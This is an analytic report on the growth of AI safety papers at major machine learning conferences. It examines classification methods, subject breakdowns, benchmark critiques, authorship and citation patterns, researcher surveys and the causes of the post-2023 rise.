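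MATS asked its early alumni how much it had affected their publications. It reports that for 78%, a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The 78% combines two different answers, since a person can say "possibly" while thinking the work would most likely have gone ahead. The effects look smaller on narrower questions. Only 10% thought MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, 14% said one to six months, and 8% said it had made the work much better.

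These estimates depend on former fellows imagining what they would have done that winter without the program. They may also feel grateful to the program, which paid for their housing and introduced them to their collaborators. A few thought they had lost something by taking part, such as a chance to become better programmers or a good relationship with a doctoral supervisor.

A more convincing study would compare applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed out. MATS has said that the people it narrowly rejects are generally quite talented, so the two groups should be fairly similar. Nanda's online course allows a smaller version of this comparison, because all 30 participants got the same training but only 10 went on to the main program. If the accepted applicants later published much more than the others, mentoring and funding would be the most likely reasons.

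## How many safety papers the main conferences accept, and on what subjects

Researchers have classified all the papers that the large machine learning conferences accept. Under the narrow definition of safety, about one accepted paper in 300 was a safety paper in 2019, and about one in 12 in 2026. Most of these safety papers are about interpretability, training methods or attacks on models. Very few are about scheming or dangerous capabilities, although fears of both are a large part of the public case for safety research.

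### How researchers make such a count

The researchers collect the title and abstract of every accepted paper from the conference proceedings or OpenReview. They use a language model to sort the papers into classes, such as safety, ethics or general machine learning, based on written definitions. They then check some of the labels by hand or with another model. They calculate safety papers as a share of all accepted papers, so that growth in the conferences isn't mistaken for growth in safety research.

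A language model classifies papers better than a keyword search does because the important words are ambiguous. "Alignment" can mean lining up two images, and "bias" is often purely statistical. Roytburg and Miller searched for papers that matched any of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. They sorted the remaining 6,442 papers by keyword. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. A paper on aligning chatbots would end up in the mixed group if it used an ethics keyword in a technical sense.

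A model that classifies papers by meaning can avoid this mistake, but its results depend on the definitions in its prompt, and it classifies each paper from the abstract alone.

### From 9 papers to 999

A tracker released in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and that NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. Its makers used the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash to sort the papers into four classes: safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the safety class.

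| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Two conferences in 2026 accepted more safety papers than all three did in 2025. If NeurIPS 2026 has the same share of safety papers among its 7,896 main-track papers, the year's total will be about 1,660.

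Between 2019 and 2026, the number of safety papers accepted at ICLR and ICML increased 111-fold, to 999. The total number of accepted papers increased 4.4-fold, and the share of them on safety increased 25-fold. If that share had stayed at its 2019 level, the two conferences would have accepted about 40 safety papers in 2026.

The 25-fold figure is uncertain because it starts from only nine papers. If the model wrongly labelled one paper in a thousand as safety, about three of those nine would be errors. The share rose about 12-fold from 2020, when there were 26 safety papers. The increase since 2023 is much more certain because it is based on hundreds of papers. The share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, and has risen by about two percentage points a year since then.

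The tracker's makers published their prompts and the model's reasoning for each paper, so anyone can look for mistakes. They revised the prompt until they thought the classification was fair, but did not give an error rate when they announced the results.

### A second count, with error checks

Silva covered 69,290 main-track papers from 2020 to 2025 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, three conferences on language processing and three on ethics and society. Safety papers increased from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when they outnumbered ethics papers (1,213) for the first time. The number of safety papers grew 38-fold because the total number of accepted papers grew 2.9-fold and the share on safety grew 13-fold.

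DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first assigned each paper to a class, choosing safety or ethics in unclear cases. This left 3,172 possible safety papers. A later version of the model, with a much longer prompt, then assessed how central safety was to each one. It kept only the 2,182 papers in which safety was the main goal or as important as any other goal.

To check the labels, Silva gave samples of the papers to Gemma 4, a model from a different family. Simple agreement can be misleading here, because two models that both reject nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

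κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In 98% of cases, the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper, with a kappa of 0.89 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). In 85% of cases, they agreed on whether safety or ethics was central enough to a paper, but kappa was only 0.46, which implies that they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance alone.

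One of the study's authors then labelled the cases where the models disagreed. On centrality, the author agreed with the DeepSeek model in 29 of 34 cases. On the first-stage decision, the author agreed with it in 12 of 30, and in the other 18 it had kept papers that it should have dropped. The second stage can remove many of these. Because the author checked only disagreements, the check could not catch papers that both models misclassified in the same way.

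The centrality test strongly affects the apparent speed of growth. According to Silva, the safety share before the test was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in every year. Without the test, the share would have risen from roughly 2% in 2020 to 8% in 2025, which is a three- or fourfold rise, compared with 13-fold with the test. Silva rightly says that both series have the same shape, and the rise in percentage points is solid, but the multiple depends on the least reliable label in the study.

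The tracker and Silva's study give similar shares: 0.7% and 0.5% in 2020, 1.5% in both for 2023, 4.2% and 4.0% in 2024, and 6.1% and 6.4% in 2025. This agreement is limited evidence that the shares are accurate, because the two counts overlap in their data and methods. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR supplied 59% of Silva's papers, and for 2020, 2022 and 2023 the two counts include the same number of papers from those conferences. Both also used DeepSeek models and almost identical classes. If these models tend to misclassify a certain kind of paper as safety research, both counts probably contain the error. The comparison with Gemma is better evidence that the labels don't depend on one family of models, although Gemma used the same definitions.

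### A wider definition and a flat share

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University uses a much wider definition. It counts research on making AI systems work as intended "with minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions. That covers robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, testing, and systems that work well with people. ETO normally leaves out research agendas, so it might not count *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

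In *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO used this definition and found about 45,000 safety articles published between 2018 and 2023. Annual output grew by 312%, or just over fourfold, but safety remained about 2% of AI research. ETO's earlier report, *The state of global AI safety research*, covered 2017 to 2022 and found about 30,000 articles and the same 2% share.

ETO's newest data, for 2019 to 2024, include 11,829 AI safety articles with an author at an American organisation. These are 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. American output grew by 66% over the period and Chinese output by 365%. In *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, ETO put AI research on medicine at nearly 200,000 articles, or roughly a tenth of all English-language AI research. Safety would then be a little under 3% of all English-language AI research. ETO has also improved its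 underlying data, so the rise from 2% may not be real.

ETO's figures and the conference counts are compatible. Narrow safety research could have grown very quickly from almost nothing while the older and larger literature on robustness and explainability grew about as fast as AI research. ETO also compares safety with all AI research in English, including applied work that would never go to NeurIPS, so its 2% figure doesn't show whether safety became more prominent at the main conferences.

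The wide definition is also hard to apply consistently. ETO's *Documentation* says that staff labelled 2,806 articles to develop and test the classifier. When other researchers independently labelled 256 of them, the two sets of labels matched only 75% of the time. In testing, 73% of the articles the classifier marked as safety were about safety, and it found 80% of the safety articles. But the labelled articles were chosen partly because they might be about safety. Safety articles are much rarer in the full collection, so a larger share of the articles the classifier marks there are likely to be mistakes.

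An earlier Georgetown study, Toner and Acharya's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), started from groups of papers that cite one another. Toner and Acharya searched these groups for safety keywords, read samples, and kept eight groups containing 15,197 papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (teaching a system what its goal should be). The largest group had 4,406 papers, nearly all on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. In the classic example, a photograph of a school bus is altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a classifier labels it an ostrich. Under Silva's definition, most such work on images would count as reliability research.

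### What the safety papers are about

The tracker and Silva's study also assign each safety paper one main subject.

| Main subject | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (8.5%) | 124 (5.7%) |
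| Scalable oversight | 164 (7.0%) | 113 (5.2%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2.4%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Monitoring | 53 (2.3%) | 18 (0.8%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Agent foundations | 27 (1.2%) | 37 (1.7%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Model organisms | 5 (0.2%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| Biological risk | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |
| Other subjects | 81 (3.5%) | 151 (6.9%) |
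| Total | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Alignment training changes a model's behaviour, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer. Control research is the search for precautions that would work even if a model tried to get round them. A model organism is a model that researchers give a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, to study it.

The two counts divide work on attacks differently between red-teaming and adversarial robustness, but together these subjects make up 25% of safety papers in each. With interpretability and alignment training, they account for 73% of the tracker's safety papers and 78% of Silva's.

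In Silva's data, work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending, constraining and testing them rose from 18% to 60%. Red-teaming, safeguards and alignment training grew as companies released chat models. The number of papers on agent foundations changed little, from 6 in 2020 to about 8 in 2025, but their share fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the rest of the field grew. Silva writes, based on that share, that the subject almost disappeared.

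The two counts differ on which subject was largest in the early years. In the tracker's count, adversarial robustness was the largest from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva's count, interpretability was already the largest in 2020. At least part of the difference comes from Silva's rules, which exclude attacks on ordinary image classifiers but include interpretability research that gives general insight into how models reason, even if it studies a toy model. The counts are also small. One has 26 safety papers for 2020 and the other has 34, so a few borderline decisions can change which subject comes first.

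In a broader and older selection of papers, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found many on safe reinforcement learning, in which a system must learn by trial and error without doing damage. Silva's model classified some such papers, including those on cautious reinforcement learning, as general machine learning.

### Why some subjects are scarce

Of Silva's 2,182 safety papers, only 28 are mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. This may be because referees reject such work or because researchers publish it elsewhere.

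Rejection is unlikely to be the main reason the three main conferences have so few papers on control, scheming and deception. They accept between a fifth and a third of submissions. If they accepted a quarter of interpretability papers, the 657 in the tracker came from about 2,600 submissions. If they had received as many control papers and accepted only nine, they would have rejected 99.7% of them. For scheming and deception, the figure would be 98.7%. Referees may be harder on papers about threats they can't test, but probably not to that extent. Even if the conferences accepted only one control paper in ten, nine acceptances would mean about 90 submissions in eight years.

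ICLR publishes rejected submissions, so researchers could test this directly by classifying every submission and comparing acceptance rates by subject. Neither the tracker's makers nor Silva did so.

It is more plausible that much of this work appears elsewhere. AI companies publish tests of dangerous capabilities in the reports that accompany new models. A company has little reason to wait five months for a conference decision about a model it may have replaced by then. Silva's reference for dangerous capabilities is a preprint, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, by researchers at Google DeepMind. Work on biological risk may also contain details that its authors prefer not to publish. But no one has counted company reports, preprints and forum posts by subject in the same way, so we don't know how much of the gap they would fill.

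The counting method also makes these subjects look scarcer than they are. Silva left out the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, and the tracker's totals are too low to include the NeurIPS track. Many evaluations of dangerous capabilities are benchmarks, so this omission probably affects them more than most subjects. The tables also count each paper under one main subject, so a paper about testing an interpretability method on a model built to be deceptive might appear only under interpretability.

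Scheming, monitoring and dangerous-capability evaluations were almost absent from the conferences before 2023, so totals covering six or eight years understate their current importance. A few wrong labels could double or halve the count for control or model organisms.

### Does a safety label show a safety aim?

A paper can have "safety" in its abstract without making AI safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. For example, if a larger model does better on a safety benchmark only because it knows more, a researcher can raise the score by making the model more capable, which companies would do anyway.

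To see which benchmarks had this problem, Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, so they treated it as a measure of each model's general capability. They ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the rankings were identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

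| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on oversight | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
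| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own views back | −67% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four benchmarks were no more distinct from general ability than ordinary capability tests are. Ren and colleagues concluded that intuitive arguments are a poor guide to whether a benchmark measures something other than general ability, and asked the makers of new safety benchmarks to report the correlation.

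Research can be useful for safety even when its benchmark scores correlate highly with general capabilities. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, a common measure of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models. This makes it a bad way to compare different models' calibration, but they accept that it may still be a good way to compare calibration techniques on a single model. The same could be true of GPQA. Oversight researchers use its questions to test whether a person or a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and stronger models' higher scores don't show whether a supervision method works.

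A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Separation from capability is also only one possible standard for safety research. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) defines safety by a system's potential for harm. By that standard, GPT-5 may be less safe than the older GPT-2, because it can help with tasks such as weapon design that GPT-2 could not. Greater capability can therefore make a system less safe, whereas safetywashing is possible when more capable systems score better on safety benchmarks.

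A later study found other problems in tests of AI agents. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the proportion of unsafe records that the model catches with the proportion of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets:

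F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

This was higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with usable results, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

The correlation between safety and capability also depended on the score used. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between R-Judge's F1 and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but only 0.16 when they looked just at how often models recognised safe records as safe. The benchmarks also ranked models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B came first of 18 models at avoiding harmful tasks on one benchmark and last at recognising safe records on R-Judge. A better "safety score" in a paper may therefore reflect an improvement in one narrow behaviour, or a method that exploits a weakness in the scoring.

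This critique applies most clearly to alignment training and scalable oversight, which together make up 27% of the tracker's safety papers and 23% of Silva's. Those figures do not measure how common safetywashing is, because Ren and colleagues tested benchmarks and did not classify papers, and many papers on these subjects use other evidence.

Interpretability raises a different doubt, because a researcher may want to know how a network works without being interested in safety. In Silva's data, 37% of safety abstracts describe no harm, and only 2% of interpretability abstracts mention harm to people. These figures do not prove that the safety purpose is missing, since an author may consider it too obvious to state. On the other hand, an author can easily add a sentence about safety to an abstract. The centrality test removes papers in which safety is plainly an afterthought, but it still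 relies on what the authors wrote. The counts are therefore good evidence that more authors describe their work in terms that fit the safety label, and weaker evidence about how many chose their question to reduce risk.

### The missing count of arXiv preprints

Conference counts leave out arXiv papers that never appear in a main track. These papers may be a large part of safety research, but there is no good estimate of their share.

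ETO's collection includes arXiv, but its definition is much wider and it merges preprints with their published versions. The tracker's makers offer an experimental trend line for arXiv and leave a proper extension to preprints for future work. The catalogue one researcher built with Claude by following citations now contains nearly 4,000 papers, but the researcher warns that the choice of starting papers biases it and that work from 2020 and 2021 is probably missing.

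ETO points out that the leading repositories have no single category for AI safety, so a proper count would have to classify papers from many subject areas. Small error rates would then greatly affect the count. arXiv now receives about 40,000 submissions a month across all sciences. A model that screened all of them and wrongly labelled one in a thousand as safety would add nearly 500 false safety papers a year, about two-thirds as many as the tracker found at the three conferences in 2025.

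Researchers would also have to match preprints with their workshop and conference versions. arXiv's new restrictions on surveys and position papers would make any trend harder to interpret, because safety preprints of those kinds could decline even if researchers wrote as many as before.

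## Whether academic engagement rose, and what caused it

Academic engagement means that researchers outside the safety community write safety papers, co-write them, cite them or take their subject seriously. Most safety papers at the main conferences now have no visible tie to a safety organisation. The evidence on co-authorship and citation is much weaker, because the available studies measured something slightly different from either. Researchers' attitudes had begun to change by 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Nobody has isolated the effect of moving to arXiv and the conferences, and the timing of the growth fits the arrival of capable language models better than it fits the move.

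### Who writes the papers

The makers of the conference tracker searched the safety papers for the names of known safety organisations, mentorship programs and funders. They looked on the first page, where authors list their employers, and in the acknowledgments. A language model then checked whether each match was a real connection or a passing mention. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers they could retrieve in full had a real connection and so count as safety-linked.

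| Year | Papers with full text | Safety-linked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| 2020 to 2025 | about 1,300 | about 450 | about a third |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 954 | 150 | 16% |

The middle row is approximate because it is the totals minus the 2019 and 2026 figures. Between 2019 and 2026, the yearly number of safety-linked papers rose by 145 and the number of other papers rose by 800, so the other papers account for about 85% of the growth.

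Nine papers are a poor baseline, because the 2019 share would have been 44% if one of the five linked papers had lacked its acknowledgment. The fall from about a third to 16% is better evidence, although the 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS. The makers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 count to roughly 167, but unlinked papers would still account for most of the growth unless the search had missed more than two-thirds of the links.

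It is harder to say who the unlinked authors are. A doctoral student who learned the subject on the Alignment Forum, attended a mentorship program and then joined a university group could easily write a paper that mentions none of this, and so count as unlinked. Other unlinked authors work at companies that were not on the tracker's list, so they are outsiders but not academics. Conversely, a professor with no earlier interest in safety counts as linked after thanking a safety funder for a grant, even though a study of engagement should count that professor as a newcomer.

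MATS is credited with leading the most papers, 48, followed by Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. This order depends on the counting rules, under which a mentorship program such as MATS gets credit for a paper that only thanks it, while a company gets credit only if its own staff led the work. The makers also say they credited Mila too generously. Counting any affiliation, Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

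Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, is by far the philanthropic funder that authors mention most. It appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, about 5% of the total, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute.

Universities look more prominent under wider definitions of safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI, 795 from six American universities and 383 from five companies. In ETO's data for 2019 to 2024, which use an even wider definition, eight of the ten organisations with the most safety articles are universities or academies, led by Carnegie Mellon with 646. Academics were working on robustness and reliability all along, so the change at the main conferences is mostly in who works on safety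 in the narrow sense.

A growing number of outside papers also doesn't show how much outsiders contribute, because counting them gives each one equal weight. The forum essay *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argued that people in the safety community underrated what academics had done. One commenter replied that researchers connected with effective altruism did something like 70% of the work, weighted by value. That was a personal estimate, and an academic who cared about other risks would choose different weights.

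### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller made the largest study of co-authorship, using the 6,442 safety and ethics papers they had collected. They linked every two researchers who had written a paper together, including only the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the data. Of these links, 83.1% connected two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. If two groups of similar size chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%.

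Part of the gap comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller labelled each author by the keywords in that author's papers, so writing a safety paper together moves both coauthors' labels toward safety. They tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but this cannot correct for the problem because shuffling breaks the link between labels and shared papers. Their data also contain many people between the two fields, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both.

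Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and found that 88.1% of these chains ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. With shuffled labels the figure was still 86.4%, so almost any two groups in this network would be connected mainly through the same few prolific people. In the abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics to 5% of papers, but their results are about authors.

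Another of their tests gives better evidence of a divide. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled.

None of this shows how closely safety researchers work with the rest of machine learning, because the network contains only safety and ethics papers. If a safety researcher writes a robotics paper with a colleague, the network leaves it out. The study also drops the people who would be most informative. Of the 9,634 authors who used only safety keywords, 8,401 had just one paper in the data. Some were probably machine learning researchers trying out a safety question, and others students starting their careers. Their other publications would show which, but Roytburg and Miller did not look at those.

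Evidence on ties between companies and universities is mixed. Strauss and colleagues report "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the companies and the six universities they studied, but give no figure. In the tracker's data, other organisations led at least 65 of the 107 papers with a Google DeepMind author. Both findings can be true if company researchers write mainly with fellows and nonprofits, or with universities outside those six.

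### Who cites safety research

Using its wide definition of safety research, ETO found that safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities, although the universities wrote more papers.

These totals do not show who is citing the work, or why. OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions had about 13,000 citations, which were missing from Strauss and colleagues' data. Many people cite that paper because the method makes chatbots more useful, and they need not be interested in safety. The companies' fame also makes it hard to judge the effect of venue. Anthropic's work was among the most cited, yet OpenAlex, the public database that Strauss and colleagues used, contained none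 of its papers, so they had to collect them from the company's website.

A better measure would be the share of citations to safety-linked papers that come from papers without such a link. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) used a similar approach to compare the citation habits of AI papers with different kinds of funding, and reported that those funded by large technology companies were more insular. The tracker's makers suggest a similar analysis of safety papers as future work. Until someone does it, nobody can say whether outsiders cite the safety community more than they did in 2018.

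The problem is worse for forum posts. *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* argued that neither site made it easy to cite a post in an academic paper. In the discussion, the owner of gwern.net described adding citation tags to his pages for Google Scholar, then merging duplicate entries by hand. Few forum writers would go to that trouble. A researcher who gets an idea from a post may cite a later preprint instead, or nothing, so citation counts understate the influence of forums. This also makes it harder to compare posts with preprints, since some of the extra citations a preprint gets may come from readers who would have used the post anyway.

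### What machine learning researchers think

Support for safety research grew before most safety papers were written. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that 69% of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. A 2019 survey of 524 conference authors also found a strong majority in favour of this. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such surveys. In the discussion of the 2022 results, one participant said there was no good way to tell whether the MIRI or Oxford logo had biased them.

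By 2023 many researchers gave some weight to the worst outcomes. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that year, 1,321 answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% on nearly the same question among the audience of a Harvard event on the subject, surveyed before it began. The audience had chosen to attend, and their higher mean shows how much the results can depend on who responds.

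Researchers can be concerned about AI risks without being familiar with safety research. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey sent to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and answered by 111. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also thought that people generally overstate those risks. Among the academics, 63% had never heard of scalable oversight or knew only the name. The same was true of 70% for instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival.

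The low familiarity found in Field's survey suggests that publishing in the right place is not enough. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which discusses scalable oversight, had been on arXiv for more than eight years when the survey appeared. The survey's response rate was 10%, and the people who replied were probably more interested in safety than those who did not, so familiarity across the whole profession may be even lower.

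Field also found that the respondents least familiar with safety concepts were the least concerned. Reading about safety may make people worry, or worried people may read more about it. To investigate, Field gave each respondent one of four texts at random and asked about their beliefs before and after reading it. One text, a magazine article that did not mention existential risk, served as a baseline. The design was sound, but with about 28 people per text, it could detect only large effects.

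In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory AI safety material to 28 randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and asked how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it. A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning academic, ranked first of the eight items. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard and Joe Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI, both popular in the safety community, ranked last. Respondents wanted evidence and authors who worked in AI, and disliked philosophy and an emphasis on fear. Gates and Burns concluded that the field needed more technical primers and more published papers to send to researchers.

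The study supports that conclusion's claim about style much better than its claim about publication. All eight items were essays, posts or recorded talks, so the test did not compare forum posts with papers. In the comments on *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, readers pointed out that Steinhardt's series hardly discusses the risk of catastrophe, and that nobody had asked the respondents whether they had changed their minds. Respondents may have preferred the text that challenged them least. Another reader suspected that the authors' standing mattered more than their arguments, and proposed repeating the test with the names swapped.

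Conversation may persuade researchers at least as well as reading does. Gates had earlier interviewed AI researchers about risks from advanced AI. According to *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, 51% reported five or six months later that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. There was no comparison group, and after giving an hour to the interviewer, participants may have overstated the effect out of politeness. Still, a lasting effect on about half would be large, and the interviews required no publication.

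### The charge of insularity

A field can gain many outside authors while its core group stays closed. Ahmed and co-authors argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They say four activities hold it together: web forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Each activity recruits people and produces claims that the others rely on. A student might meet the ideas on a forum, get careers advice from the same community, and then write research that the community judges.

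Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* uses interviews to make a similar case, describing a parallel system in which newcomers can train, get funding and publish without meeting anyone outside it. Much of the money comes from a few donors close to effective altruism. Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million to groups working on transformative AI since January 2024. Researchers, grantmakers and company staff often live near one another in London or the San Francisco area, and many are close friends.

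The article gives examples of the harm this can do. Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignored the established conferences and so reinvented existing methods. Critics of research on scheming compared it to ape language studies half a century ago, in which researchers hoping to find language saw it too readily. They also noted that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the papers reporting scheming.

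David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has tried to persuade the AI safety community to publish more. He reported that people usually gave him three reasons for not doing so: they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, they did not know how to write a machine learning paper, and they were too busy. A commenter on Krueger's *Publish or perish* doubted that the community was doing too little to win over academics. He argued that people in computer science departments who cared about existential risk were already doing this constantly, and that extra effort by everyone else might be better spent on the research. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research defended speed, telling Transformer that three months at the frontier was like three years elsewhere.

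In further replies to the Transformer article, one reader thought the criticism was a few years out of date. Before ChatGPT, training programs recruited mainly among rationalists and effective altruists because most interested people were there, but some now advertise on LinkedIn. Another reader pointed to the UK AI Security Institute, which had held a conference for academics and offered £15 million in grants, enough for only half the projects it wanted to fund. The first reader also asked whether academic fields are any less insular than AI safety, a fair question because neither the critics nor the defenders had compared it with, say, computer vision.

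Another claim in the replies, that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference, looks wrong. MATS had had 631 participants by September 2026, and the tracker lists 48 safety papers led by MATS at the three conferences. For half of the participants to have a paper, each paper would need six or seven of them as authors. The tracker misses some of their work, including papers at language conferences and papers led by other organisations, and recent participants have had little time to publish, but the gap is still wide.

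Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different parts of the field. The critics are describing a core of institutions and people. The tracker shows that this core writes a shrinking share of the safety papers at the main conferences, but it does much of its work elsewhere. Scheming, the subject on which the critics' charge is most serious, barely appears at those conferences. People outside the core are writing more about jailbreaks and interpretability, but this adds little independent scrutiny of claims about scheming.

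### Why the rise came in 2023 and 2024

Safety's share of accepted papers rose sharply between 2023 and 2024, after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A group that started a project that winter could have submitted it to NeurIPS in May 2023 or to ICLR that autumn, and ICLR's decisions count towards 2024. The delay is about what one would expect if ChatGPT and later models had drawn people into the field. ETO, which defines safety research much more broadly, also found an especially big jump in 2023.

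The move to arXiv and conferences fits this timing less well. By then *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had been on arXiv for more than six years, the Alignment Forum had been open for more than four, and safety workshops had been held since at least 2019. A gradual change can have a delayed effect, as papers accumulate and their readers train students, but something else must explain why growth accelerated so sharply when it did.

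The tracker's data also begin only in 2019, so they cannot show whether growth was faster after 2018 than before. Juric and colleagues found that research increased from 2015, before the forum opened, but they counted a much broader literature.

The strongest rival explanation is that capable language models gave researchers something to study. A doctoral student with a modest budget can test a chat model for dangerous answers but could not have done so in 2018. The availability of these models also explains why growth was fast in subjects such as red-teaming, which need a model that people can talk to, and absent in agent foundations, which does not need one. Because anyone can use the models, it also explains why so many new authors have no link to the safety community.

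Relabelling probably accounts for some of the rise. Once safety became fashionable, researchers had a reason to describe work on reliability or explanation as safety research. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and Sarah Wiegreffe made this point about mechanistic interpretability in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." One could check whether authors whose first safety paper appeared in 2024 had earlier published similar work under another label. If most had, the figures would overstate how many people changed what they study.

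Funding also mattered, but it doesn't explain the jump, because some of it came too late and some went to people who weren't writing these papers. Grants that Coefficient Giving made from January 2024 are unlikely to have paid for many papers accepted that year. It had already funded safety research for years under its old name, yet only about one paper in 20 lists it as a funder. Philanthropy could have had a larger indirect effect by paying for the programs and nonprofits whose early papers others built on. The British grants suggest that by 2025 more academics wanted to do this work than funders could support, although some may have become interested only because money was available.

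Companies were also hiring, and students tend to choose topics that lead to jobs. Applications to MATS rose about 20-fold in three years, according to Transformer. Hiring brings students into the subject but then takes many of them out of academia. No one has compared job advertisements with the topics of papers year by year, so any estimate of the size of this effect is a guess.

Public concern made the subject more respectable. In May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe", and Saphra compared their attitude to people's suspicion of someone recruiting for a religion. She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. But neither ChatGPT nor the statement can explain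 the rise in support between 2016 and 2022, which came before both. Early papers such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* might have contributed, as might the rapid progress of deep learning in those years.

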